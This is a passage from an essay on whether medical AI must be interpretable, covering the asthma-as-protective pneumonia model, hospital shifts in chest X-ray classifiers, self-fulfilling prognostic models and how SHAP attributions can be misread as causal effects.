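Theories have also hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. Another false theory, about how cancer drugs act, led doctors to give women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy together with bone marrow transplants.

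In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET), researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to protect against cancer. The researchers stopped the trial early because cancer and death were more common among people who took the supplements than in the comparison group.

These cases show that a plausible explanation of why a treatment should work is weak evidence that it does. About nine out of ten drugs that enter development are never approved, though most of them presumably had a plausible explanation too.

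Trials exposed the bad stories, but researchers usually validate predictive models on old cases, without intervening. A randomized trial of a drug estimates P(recovery | do(drug)), which is what a patient deciding whether to take it wants to know. A good result on old cases shows that the inputs were associated with the outcome in similar patients who received the same care.

Suppose a hospital has a well-validated model that predicts which patients will die within a year, and gives extra nursing visits to the hundred at highest risk. The validation is evidence that these patients are likely to die, but not that the visits will help them, or help them more than they would help patients at lower risk. Some of the highest-risk patients may be too ill to benefit.

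London is aware of this, and warns that people who can see the associations in a model may mistake them for causes. London also recommends testing a model as researchers test a drug, with a prospective trial that treats using the model as the treatment, compares it with standard care and measures outcomes that matter to patients. A health service could pick half its wards at random to use the model and count the deaths in both halves. If fewer patients died where staff used it, the service would have learned that using the model saves lives, even if nobody could say how it worked, and the comparison with aspirin would then be a good one.

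Some people who share London's conclusion would not require predictive tools to be tested the way treatments are. David Naylor, a physician who worked with Hinton on a pair of articles about AI in medicine, told the University of Toronto that such tools are "not reasonably subject to the same type of testing" as treatments, although hospitals have to validate them and assess their impact. Randomized trials of every tool may well be impractical, but a tool that has not been through one lacks the kind of evidence that trials provide for drugs.

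*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) raises the separate objection that medicine involves relationships between people as well as cures. Patients want answers to key questions about their treatment, even if a reliable black box can be as trustworthy as a drug that nobody understands. A psychiatrist who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why this patient should take it rather than something else. If a black box chose the treatment, the psychiatrist might be able to say little more than that the model is usually right.

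London would answer that doctors already make many judgements they can't fully explain. Patients in a clinic are often older or sicker than those in the trials, so doctors adjust by drawing on associations from their own experience. The computer scientist David Bau, in *In Code We Trust?* (2017), grants that a deep network goes through far more tests than any person we might hire to do the same job.

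But Hinton's example makes the comparison between people and machines look easier than it is, because anyone can look at the digit and confirm that it is a 2. If a radiologist and a network disagree about a shadow on a lung, looking at the scan again may not show who is right.

### What a good test score can hide

Many of Bau's physician friends regard rigorous testing as the ultimate proof that something is useful. Bau disagrees, partly because nobody can test a model thoroughly. A model with only 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible input combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

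This sounds more damaging than it is. To estimate how often a model errs, testers need a sample of the cases it will meet, and the number of possible cases hardly matters. If a model gets 5 percent of cases wrong and the testers draw 10,000 at random, the standard error of their estimate is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000) ≈ 0.002

so they will usually be within half a percentage point of the truth. Pollsters can likewise survey a large country without asking everyone. An average can still conceal a rare and terrible mistake, but that is a narrower problem than Bau describes.

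Bau's other reason is much stronger. A sample is a good guide only if the world hasn't changed since the sample was collected, and people keep changing the world. Climates, governments and businesses change, and whenever someone builds a new computer system, others try to beat it.

A model can also fail because it has moved to another hospital. John Zech and colleagues documented this in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018). They trained a neural network to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of the images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at the NIH. Because of this gap, someone who knew only which institution each X-ray came from could have ranked the images by likelihood of pneumonia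 with an AUC of 0.861.

Networks correctly identified the institution for more than 99.9 percent of the images. When the researchers tested the pneumonia model on new patients from the same two institutions, its AUC was 0.931. On X-rays from Indiana University, which had supplied none of the training images, its AUC was 0.815. The chance of ranking a healthy patient above one with pneumonia was therefore about 7 percent at the original institutions and more than 18 percent at Indiana.

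As with the wolves in the snow, the first test could not expose the problem, because the new patients' X-rays contained the same clues as the training images. The association between institution and pneumonia was real at those two places but useless in Indiana. Rudin mentions another failure, in which machine-learning pollution models rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe.

Defenders of testing can fairly reply that a better test caught the mistake. Nobody had to understand the network to see its score drop in Indiana. London recommends this kind of check, with developers testing a model on several data sets that reflect the variety of places where people will use it, looking for the conditions under which it fails, and continuing to check it after hospitals adopt it. London also says hospitals should use a model only for the tasks on which it has passed testing, much as regulators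 approve a drug for particular illnesses.

Caruana's point from the 2017 debate still has some force. Developers can't test a model everywhere, so they need some idea of what might go wrong. If they learned that a network was relying on the corner of an X-ray, where staff often place markers, they would have good reason to try it at another hospital. They would also know what to fix, whereas the drop in the score shows only that something is wrong. But they would still need the test to find out whether the AUC in Indiana was going to be 0.9 or 0.6.

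Careful testing is therefore enough to show how reliable a model is on cases from the same sources as the test cases, as long as those sources do not change. Hospitals often want more than that, and the third premise is true only if they keep testing.

### Whether the more accurate model saves more lives

London argues that in high-volume work such as reading scans, a test that misses more cases than the best available alternative leads to avoidable illness and death. London therefore considers a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that patients benefit in some other way.

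Hatherley and colleagues object that even if a trial shows that a system diagnoses better than experts, patients may not do better. The system's output goes to a clinician, who may ignore it, misread it or trust it too much, so the benefit to patients depends on the clinician as well as the system.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors working alone would miss 1,000 cancers. A black box would flag 950 of them and an interpretable model 930, and both raise equally many false alarms. If doctors acted on every warning, choosing the interpretable model would cost 20 patients their diagnosis. But if they acted on 90 percent of the interpretable model's warnings and 80 percent of the black box's, the interpretable model would lead to treatment for 837 patients and the black box for 760. In general, the black box is better only if

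950 × (share of its warnings that doctors act on) > 930 × (share of the interpretable model's warnings that doctors act on)

With 90 percent on the right-hand side, doctors would have to act on more than 88 percent of the black box's warnings.

Algorithm aversion gives some reason to expect a gap of this kind. Psychologists use the term for people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it perform well, and even when following it would produce better results. Hatherley and colleagues report that this is most common among users who are experts in the subject, who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or who find it opaque, and all three could easily be true of a doctor using a black-box system.

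They also cite interviews with pathologists, some of whom wanted a system that would only draw their attention to suspicious parts of an image. One said that such a system "doesn't have to be very accurate", because the pathologist would look at the area anyway. For that purpose, knowing why the system picked out an area may be more useful than a slight improvement in accuracy.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that patients may fare better with a less accurate model because it is interpretable, but they give no case where this happened. Finding out how people actually respond to explanations requires experiments. Patients may agree with London. In a study of citizens' juries, which ask members of the public to deliberate on a policy, participants were less inclined to value interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other settings.

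The two sides disagree less than they appear to. If the invented numbers were real, London could accept the interpretable model, since patients would get some benefit to offset the lost accuracy. They still disagree about who has to supply the evidence. London assumes that the more accurate model is better until someone shows otherwise. Hatherley and colleagues think that nobody knows in advance which model will do more good, and they seem to be right, at least when a clinician decides how to use the model's predictions. If software acted on the predictions directly, algorithm aversion would no longer matter and London's assumption would be much easier to defend.

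*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* describes the "reconciliation problem", in which a doctor who disagrees with a black box has no rational way to settle the disagreement because they cannot follow its reasoning. One solution is to use the model only where the doctor can check its answer. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* compares this to using a spelling checker. A writer may overlook a mistake but can confirm it once the program points it out. Likewise, a model might suggest a diagnosis that the doctor had not thought of but could then verify independently.

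Judges face a related difficulty with COMPAS, whose scores leave out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to factor it in themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Judges who assume the score already includes the seriousness of the crime will give it too little weight, and even those who know it is missing can't tell how far to adjust the score.

Sometimes the dispute is about the reasons for a decision. When doctors want to withdraw treatment from a dying patient, the family may suspect that the hospital is rationing care and only pretending that further treatment is futile. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that a lack of transparency about the reason is a key contributor to such disputes. A more accurate forecast of death might partly offset this, but it would not show the family whether the hospital's real reason was futility or rationing.

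### Hurricanes

Weather forecasting is the best current example of accuracy without explanation. Conventional models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will move. AI models instead learn from records of past weather. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of storms very well that year, its first season in use there.

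All four of London's premises look strong here. No short list of rules could forecast a hurricane, and the black box performs well compared with the physics-based models. The comparison with aspirin is barely necessary, because an emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate a town is like the person with the umbrella. The manager needs to know where the storm will go and isn't trying to steer it.

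The tests are also unusually good. Forecasters can check a five-day forecast against the storm's actual path five days later, and the forecast cannot have affected that path. Testing also continues with each new storm. If a warmer ocean began to produce storms unlike any in the training data, forecasters would see the errors grow within a season or two, and they could still use the physics-based models. That would be too late for a town in the path of the first such storm, which is one good reason for the center to keep people and other models involved.

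Finally, better forecasts of a storm's path give people more time to evacuate, so refusing to use this model until someone could explain it would probably lead to more deaths.

The case would be different if the model predicted how many people a hurricane would kill. Officials who saw a high number might evacuate the coast, few people would die, and the forecast would look wrong because officials had acted on it. The model's score on past storms would also depend on the evacuations officials had ordered at the time.

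### When accuracy is enough

Bau accepts that tests are enough if "the world never changes" and there are few possible inputs. Krakovna suggests that understanding would matter less if AI systems were completely robust and made no mistakes. Hurricane forecasting meets none of these conditions, since the weather changes, there are countless possible inputs and every forecast is somewhat wrong. Forecasters can still rely on the model because they soon learn how large its errors are.

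The conditions that matter seem to be these:

1. The decision depends on what will happen, and not on what would happen if somebody intervened on one of the model's inputs.
2. Acting on the prediction does not change the outcome that testers compare it with. If it does, somebody has run a trial of using the model.
3. The outcomes become known soon, including those of people whom the model rated badly.
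4. The test cases come from the places where people will use the model, and the testing continues after they start.
5. Users can act on the output as it stands, or can check it in some other way.
6. Nobody has a right to reasons that the accuracy figure does not supply.

Even when all six hold, a black box has a claim only if no interpretable model does about as well.

The pneumonia model failed the fourth condition when it was moved to Indiana, though a hospital could fix that by testing it locally. Credit scoring is harder to test because a lender may wait years to learn who defaults, and by then the economy may have changed. The lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its records mostly cover applicants the model scored well. It could fill this gap by lending to a small random sample of applicants the model would reject, but it would probably lose money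 on many of them. Testing could not meet the last condition in Europe, where the Austrian phone customer has a right to an explanation however accurate the score is.

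## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, American researchers built a neural network that predicted deaths among pneumonia patients more accurately than their other models, but they decided it was too dangerous to use. Both sides of the argument about accuracy cite the case and draw opposite lessons from it.

### The rule and the decision

The researchers wanted to cut the cost of treating pneumonia by identifying patients who could safely recover at home. The average patient cost 18 to 28 times as much to treat in hospital as at home, according to a later paper from the project, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005).

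In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals in the late 1980s. About 11 percent had died. They trained eight types of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. If a model predicted a very low risk of death for a new patient, a doctor could take that as a reason to send the patient home.

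One of the eight was a set of if-then rules, such as "if the patient is under 23 and has enough oxygen in the blood, predict low risk". The doctors on the project wanted the death rate among patients labelled low-risk to be at most about 1 percent. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports a version that met this target, with 15 deaths among the 1,521 test patients it labelled low-risk. But all 1,521 had been in hospital, so the test could not show how many would have died at home.

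The program learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, tells the story in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). When the researchers asked the doctors about the rule, the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals probably admitted them at once, possibly straight to intensive care. This early treatment worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients.

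If the rules contained this pattern, the neural network had almost certainly learned it too. The network was the more accurate model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports its AUC on one of the project's datasets as 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. On the records from the 78 hospitals, the gap was only about 0.02.

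The group chose logistic regression anyway. The regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. The researchers knew of ways to correct the network for asthma too, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also get aggressive treatment and do well, for example, the network might recommend sending them home.

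### A second look at the same patients

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a type of model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still possible to read. A generalized additive model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The baseline is β₀, and each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one input, such as age, adds to or subtracts from the log odds. Logistic regression requires every curve to be a straight line, but this algorithm learns the shape of each curve from the data.

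A patient with a 10 percent risk has a score of about −2.2. By the model's estimate, a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which brings the score to −1.2 and the risk to about 23 percent. A doctor can read this off a graph, since there is one for each input. To capture inputs that matter in combination, the researchers added terms for pairs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The final model used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a black-box method that combines many decision trees. On these records, the researchers got a model they could read without giving up any accuracy.

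The asthma pattern appeared again, along with others that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The old rule learner had not found these other patterns, but Caruana believes the neural network had. If so, the group was right to suspect that asthma was not the only problem.

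The graphs also revealed oddities in the records. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. The database had stored every normal or missing heart rate as zero.

### Right about the ward and wrong about home

Some invented numbers show how acting on a correct prediction could have killed people. Suppose a hospital has treated 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of them asthmatic. It puts every asthmatic in intensive care, and 6 percent of them die. The other 900 patients get the usual care, and 10 percent of them die. If the hospital sent the asthmatics home instead, 30 percent of them would die.

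A model trained on this hospital's records gives asthmatics a risk of 6 percent and everyone else 10 percent. Both figures are exactly right under current practice. Now the hospital starts to send home anyone whose predicted risk is below 8 percent. All the asthmatics in the next 1,000 patients go home, and 30 of the 100 die instead of 6. The model has caused 24 deaths without making a single error about the patients it learned from, because

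P(death | asthma) = 6 percent

P(death | asthma, do(send home)) = 30 percent

Requiring every input to be a cause of the outcome would not have prevented this. If the asthmatics are otherwise like the other patients, then asthma is a cause of survival in this hospital, because it gets them into intensive care. The hospital needs to know the causal effect of its own decision, which means knowing what would happen to asthmatics if it stopped sending them there.

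### What Caruana and London make of the case

Caruana concludes that people need to see what a model has learned before they let it influence treatment. The researchers asked about the asthma rule because it looked so wrong, but nobody could have spotted the same problem by reading the network's hundreds of weights.

London instead concludes that the model should be used only for questions its data can answer. The model was "actuarially correct", since asthmatics did die less often under standard care. It looks biased only to someone who expects it to estimate each patient's risk before any treatment. No model could have learned this risk from these records, for asthmatics or for anyone else, because every outcome partly reflected the care the patient received. Whether to send asthmatics home is a causal question that the data could not answer.

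Caruana agrees that an insurer predicting its costs would want the model unchanged, and that whether such a model is right depends on what people use it for. The two disagree about how anyone would notice that a model is wrong for its intended use.

The project's own papers give London some support. The researchers recognized the general problem without looking inside any model, because it was enough to know that the records contained no patients treated at home. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino and colleagues had listed this assumption as a limitation two years earlier.

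But they adopted the assumption anyway, for practical reasons, and planned to check it later. A reader can't tell from a general warning like this which patients will be hurt if the assumption is false. The asthma rule identified a particular group, and any doctor could see why the assumption might fail for them. London's account leaves out this advantage of being able to read the model.

London also suggests that with fuller records of treatment, even a simple model would learn that asthmatics are in great danger without intensive care. A model could learn this only if some asthmatics had gone without intensive care. In the invented hospital every asthmatic received it, so more detailed records would not help.

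### Testing on past patients, and testing on new ones

The dangerous model would have scored better than a corrected one in validation on past data. Suppose the only input is whether the patient has asthma. On the records of the 1,000 invented patients, a model that ranks asthmatics as safer than everyone else has an AUC of 0.52. Correcting it to rank them as more at risk lowers the AUC to 0.48.

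Testing the model at other hospitals might not reveal the problem either. The chest X-ray network failed in Indiana because it relied on clues specific to the places where it was trained. But hospitals everywhere have reason to treat asthmatics with pneumonia aggressively, and the pneumonia records already came from 23 states.

A trial could reveal the harm. The most direct one would randomly assign patients to go home or stay in hospital, but Cooper and colleagues ruled that out as unethical because some severely ill patients would be sent home. They proposed randomizing doctors instead, so that only some had access to the model, and comparing how the two groups' patients did.

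This is the kind of trial London recommends, but the evidence would come from patients' deaths. If the doctors with access followed the invented model, 24 asthmatics in every 1,000 patients would die unnecessarily. Even then, the researchers might not be sure the model was harmful. With 1,000 patients in each group, they would count about 120 deaths with the model and 96 without it, a difference that just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. They would have to look at asthmatics separately, which requires someone to have thought of asthma. In practice, many doctors would probably overrule the model and keep their asthmatic patients in hospital, which would save lives but also make the flaw harder to detect.

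Asking a doctor about a strange rule takes very little effort and puts nobody at risk, so it is well worth doing before the trial. It cannot replace the trial, because a model with no strange rules might still do harm.

### Repairing the asthma term

Caruana and colleagues say that once they had spotted the problem, they could correct it by changing the weight on asthma from negative "to positive (or to zero)". These corrections are quite different, because a positive weight would raise the predicted risk for patients with asthma, while a zero weight would leave it unchanged.

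In the invented hospital, the score is −2.75 for asthmatics and −2.20 for everyone else, so asthma contributes −0.55. Setting that weight to zero removes the misleading association but doesn't replace it with the causal effect. Asthmatics then get the same 10 percent predicted risk as other patients, but their true risk at home is 30 percent, which would require a weight of +1.35. In a model with many inputs, a zero weight gives a young asthmatic with mild symptoms the same predicted risk as a young patient without asthma who has the same symptoms, and the hospital might send both of them home.

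Giving asthma a positive weight would at least make it raise the predicted risk, as it should. But the records don't show how large the weight should be, because no asthmatic in them stayed at home, so doctors would have to set it from other knowledge. The edit would also leave everyone else's predicted risk at 10 percent, which is their risk under usual care, and nobody knows what their risk would be at home.

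The 2015 paper mentions other repairs that could have worked on the neural network. One was to record every asthmatic as having died, which the paper admits would confuse getting care with dying. Another was to delete asthma from the inputs, although Caruana wrote two years later that removing such variables doesn't solve the problem. One likely reason is that a retrained model could learn part of the same pattern from wheezing, which was also an input. Caruana prefers to keep the variable so that people can see it and edit its effect.

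### Patterns that look right

The researchers caught the asthma rule because it contradicted what doctors believed. Intuition is much less useful for catching misleading patterns that match it.

Suppose diabetics in the invented hospital get somewhat more attention than other patients, and 12 percent of them die, but 25 percent would die at home. The model would associate diabetes with a slightly higher risk of death. Any doctor would expect that, so probably nobody would question it. Yet the predicted risk is less than half the risk that matters when deciding whether to send a diabetic home because, as with asthma, the model learned from patients who got hospital care.

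The 2015 model had a real pattern of this sort. It assigned a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. This explanation makes sense, and the association may be reliable as long as doctors keep ordering tests the same way. But if a hospital ordered fewer tests to save money, the model would rate its patients as lower risk even though they were no healthier.

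The doctors' explanation of the asthma rule was itself an intuitive story. The 2015 paper states as fact that asthmatics usually went directly to intensive care, but in Caruana's later account the doctors said only that this had probably happened. If intensive care saved the asthmatics, sending them home would be deadly. But they might have survived mainly because they came in early, while the pneumonia was still mild, in which case some of them might have been fine at home with antibiotics. Keeping asthmatics in hospital was clearly the safer choice until someone found out which explanation was right, but the doctors' story did not establish how dangerous it would be to send them home.

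Caruana and colleagues warn that their graphs accurately show how the model makes its predictions but still rest on correlation, and that adding or removing other inputs would change some of the curves.

### When a prediction changes the treatment

The group never used the network on patients, so its predictions affected nobody's care. When a hospital acts on a model's predictions, it changes the outcomes that people later use to judge the model.

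*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping most.

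Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast ones survive for six months. Without it, only 20 of those with fast tumours do. Once the hospital adopts the model, 20 more patients die within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Staff who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

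By contrast, asthmatics in the invented hospital would begin to die at a rate of 30 percent while the model still ranked them as the safest patients, and its AUC would fall from 0.52 to 0.41. Monitoring would raise an alarm, but only after the deaths.

A falling score can also mean that a model is helping patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, and the patients recover. The model then appears to have overestimated the danger, so a hospital might stop using it even though it was saving lives.

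Checking calibration does not solve this. If a model is calibrated, then 10 percent of the patients given a 10 percent risk of death die, for example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either patients got the same treatment as before, or the treatment changed only where it had no effect. The proofs cover a simple setting with one yes-or-no input and a past in which either everybody or nobody got the treatment. Real hospitals are more complicated, but there is no obvious reason why the danger would disappear there.

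Retraining can make matters worse. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model used to decide who may go on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model predicts a 9 percent chance of survival for patients with failing lungs who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital's cutoff is 10 percent, so it refuses them the machine and they die. When engineers retrain the model on records that include these deaths, it predicts a zero percent chance of survival for such patients.

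### Predicting what each decision would lead to

The pneumonia researchers had one risk for each patient and needed two, the risk in hospital and the risk at home. Statisticians call this prediction under intervention. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) writes the two quantities as

E[Y(1) | X] and E[Y(0) | X]

For the pneumonia decision, Y(1) is a patient's outcome if the hospital admits them, Y(0) is their outcome if it sends them home, and X is everything the model knows about them. The invented asthmatics have a 6 percent risk if admitted and a 30 percent risk if sent home, so anyone who saw both numbers would admit them.

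Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, call the claim that prediction models without causal knowledge are futile or harmful "overstated and misleading". Such models are meant to estimate how likely an outcome is, not what would change it. This is a fair defence of a model used only to tell people what to expect, and Balcarcel and colleagues agree that causal methods may be unnecessary there, but it does not cover a model used to decide which patients go home.

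In 1997 Cooper and colleagues were already planning to predict outcomes separately for patients treated in hospital and at home, using a new database that included both. By 2005 they had records of 2,287 such patients. They also no longer counted survival alone as success, and instead predicted whether a patient would have a "dire outcome", which meant dying within 30 days, having a severe complication, or going into intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock. An asthmatic patient who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care would therefore count as having a dire outcome. A neural network again made the best predictions.

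Including people treated at home does not make the two groups comparable, because doctors choose whom to send home. Suppose that half of all asthmatics with pneumonia have a mild case, and that 10 percent of mild cases and 50 percent of severe ones would die if treated at home. If every asthmatic with pneumonia were treated at home, 30 percent would die. But doctors send home 90 patients with mild cases and only 10 with severe ones. Nine of the mild patients and five of the severe ones die, so the records show a death rate at home of 14 percent, less than half the rate if all asthmatics were treated there.

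If the records say who was severely ill, an analyst can correct for this by working out the death rate for each group and averaging them in the right proportions:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 percent

If the doctors judged severity by looking at the patient and never recorded their judgment, the analyst has only the 14 percent figure. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* mentions a human decision-maker's assessment as an example of the unrecorded factors that can make these methods fail. A randomized trial would avoid the problem, but the researchers had rejected such a trial for pneumonia as unethical.

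Testing the predictions is difficult too, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under the other decision. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes one way to test them for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Researchers estimate how long each person who took statins would have survived without them, then compare the model's predictions with those estimates, so the test depends on how accurate the estimates are. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* concludes that people can calculate risks under hypothetical treatments only by making causal assumptions they cannot test.

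## Whether explaining a model reveals causes in the world

The doctors who made sense of the asthma rule relied on knowledge about hospitals that wasn't in the model. Someone who has only a black box can't even read the rule, so they often use a post hoc explanation to find out which inputs mattered most. Those inputs aren't necessarily causes of the outcome. If a model predicts kidney disease accurately and relies heavily on whether patients take insulin, that doesn't show that insulin harms the kidneys.

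### How SHAP divides up a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a popular feature attribution method, which scores each input for its share in a model's output. The scores are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings according to what each member contributes. SHAP treats the inputs as the team and divides among them the difference between the prediction for one person and the average prediction.

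For example, suppose a model estimates the risk of kidney disease from two yes-or-no inputs, hypertension (high blood pressure) and insulin use:

| | No insulin | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| No hypertension | 10 percent | 30 percent |
| Hypertension | 20 percent | 60 percent |

If the four groups are equally large, the average prediction is 30 percent. The prediction for a patient with hypertension who takes insulin is 60 percent, so there are 30 points to divide.

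To divide the 30 points between the two inputs, we reveal them one at a time. If we first learn that the patient has hypertension, the expected prediction rises from 30 percent to 40, the average of 20 and 60. Learning about the insulin then raises it to 60, so hypertension contributes 10 points and insulin 20. If we learn about the insulin first, the expected prediction rises from 30 to 45 and then to 60, so each contributes 15. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 12.5 points for hypertension and 17.5 for insulin.

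The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs and S is any set of inputs that leaves out input i. The sum runs over all such sets, and v(S) is the prediction we would expect if we knew only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, this fraction is always ½, so insulin gets ½ × (45 − 30) + ½ × (60 − 40) = 17.5.

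Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up a score for each input, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. These conditions concern only the scores and the model, not causes in the world.

There is a complication when inputs are correlated. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the example of a model that copies its first input and ignores its second:

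f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

Suppose the two inputs are always equal, and are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. When both are 1, the prediction is 1, which is ½ above the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee's definition lets us use the second input to infer the first, so each input gets ¼ of credit, although the model ignores the second. In practice, Lundberg and Lee approximate their definition by treating the inputs as independent, which gives ½ to the first input and nothing to the second.

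Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is better than the definition. To learn what a model does with an input, one should set that input and leave the others as they were, which is an intervention on a computer program. A good attribution can therefore show what causes a model's output, but it is still unclear whether it also shows what causes the disease.

### Three wrong lessons about kidney disease

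Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, tested this with simulated patients, whose diseases had causes that the researchers knew because they had chosen them. The simulation had three parts:

- smoking → hypertension → kidney disease
- age → kidney disease, and age → hospital ← kidney disease
- insulin ← diabetes → kidney disease

Smoking causes kidney disease only by raising blood pressure, while age causes it directly. Both age and kidney disease make people more likely to be in hospital. Diabetes also causes kidney disease, and it leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which does not harm the kidneys.

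The researchers then imagined a hospital that wants to diagnose kidney disease. It records each patient's age and whether they smoke, have hypertension or take insulin, but not whether they have diabetes. The researchers trained XGBoost, a black-box method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, on 20,000 simulated patients and tested it on another 100,000. The model had an AUC of 0.80 and was well calibrated, so it would have passed the usual checks.

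Smoking had the lowest SHAP importance of the four inputs. The model predicted lower risk for older patients than for younger ones, and insulin had the strongest association with high risk. Someone who took these results as facts about kidneys would conclude that smoking hardly matters, growing older protects people, and insulin is the greatest danger.

The result for smoking arises because hypertension is an intermediate step between smoking and kidney disease. In an invented example, 60 percent of smokers and 30 percent of non-smokers have hypertension. Kidney disease affects 20 percent of people with hypertension and 5 percent of people without it, whether or not they smoke. Then 14 percent of smokers get the disease, against 9.5 percent of non-smokers, and smoking is responsible for nearly a third of the smokers' cases. But once the model has a patient's blood pressure as an input, adding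 whether they smoke does not improve its prediction, so smoking gets a score near zero.

Age looks protective because the model's training data included only people in hospital. Being in hospital is a collider, a variable that two others both affect. Selecting people by a collider can create an association that does not exist in the general population, or reverse one that does.

Suppose a town has 1,000 younger people, 100 of whom have kidney disease, and 1,000 older people, 200 of whom have it. The hospital admits 50 percent of the younger people with the disease and 5 percent of those without it. It admits 80 percent of the older people with the disease and 50 percent of those without it, because older people have many other reasons to be there. The hospital then has 95 younger patients, 50 of whom (53 percent) have kidney disease, and 560 older patients, 160 of whom (29 percent) have it.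 The disease is therefore more common among the hospital's younger patients, even though it is twice as common among older people in the town.

Insulin looks harmful because diabetes is a confounder that the model has no record of. A prescription for insulin is good evidence that a patient has diabetes, so the model uses the prescription as a substitute for the diagnosis. Carriero and colleagues expect that insulin would stop being an important predictor if the hospital recorded diabetes. Concluding that insulin is harmful is the most dangerous of the three misreadings, because diabetics who stopped taking it would not help their kidneys and would probably get sicker.

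In each of these cases, SHAP correctly showed how the model used its inputs, and the patterns the model used did exist among the hospital's patients. Carriero and colleagues even suggest that it could be worth keeping age in the model, as long as people use the model in similar hospitals.

The simulation was designed to produce these errors, so it shows that an accurate model can mislead in this way but not how often real models do. Its causal structures are ordinary, though, and each misleading result required only one extra variable. Real models may have hundreds of inputs, and usually nobody has a complete diagram of the causes to check them against.

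### Why a transparent model would mislead too

If the hospital had used logistic regression, anyone could have read the weights without SHAP. They would have shown much the same pattern, near zero for smoking, negative for age, and large and positive for insulin, because the regression would have learned from the same patients.

Reading every weight in a regression as a causal effect is a mistake that epidemiologists call the Table 2 fallacy. Carriero and colleagues explain that the assumptions needed to justify this reading typically hold for at most one input. In their simulation, a researcher must leave hypertension out of the regression to estimate the full effect of smoking but include it to estimate the effect of hypertension, so no single regression can estimate both.

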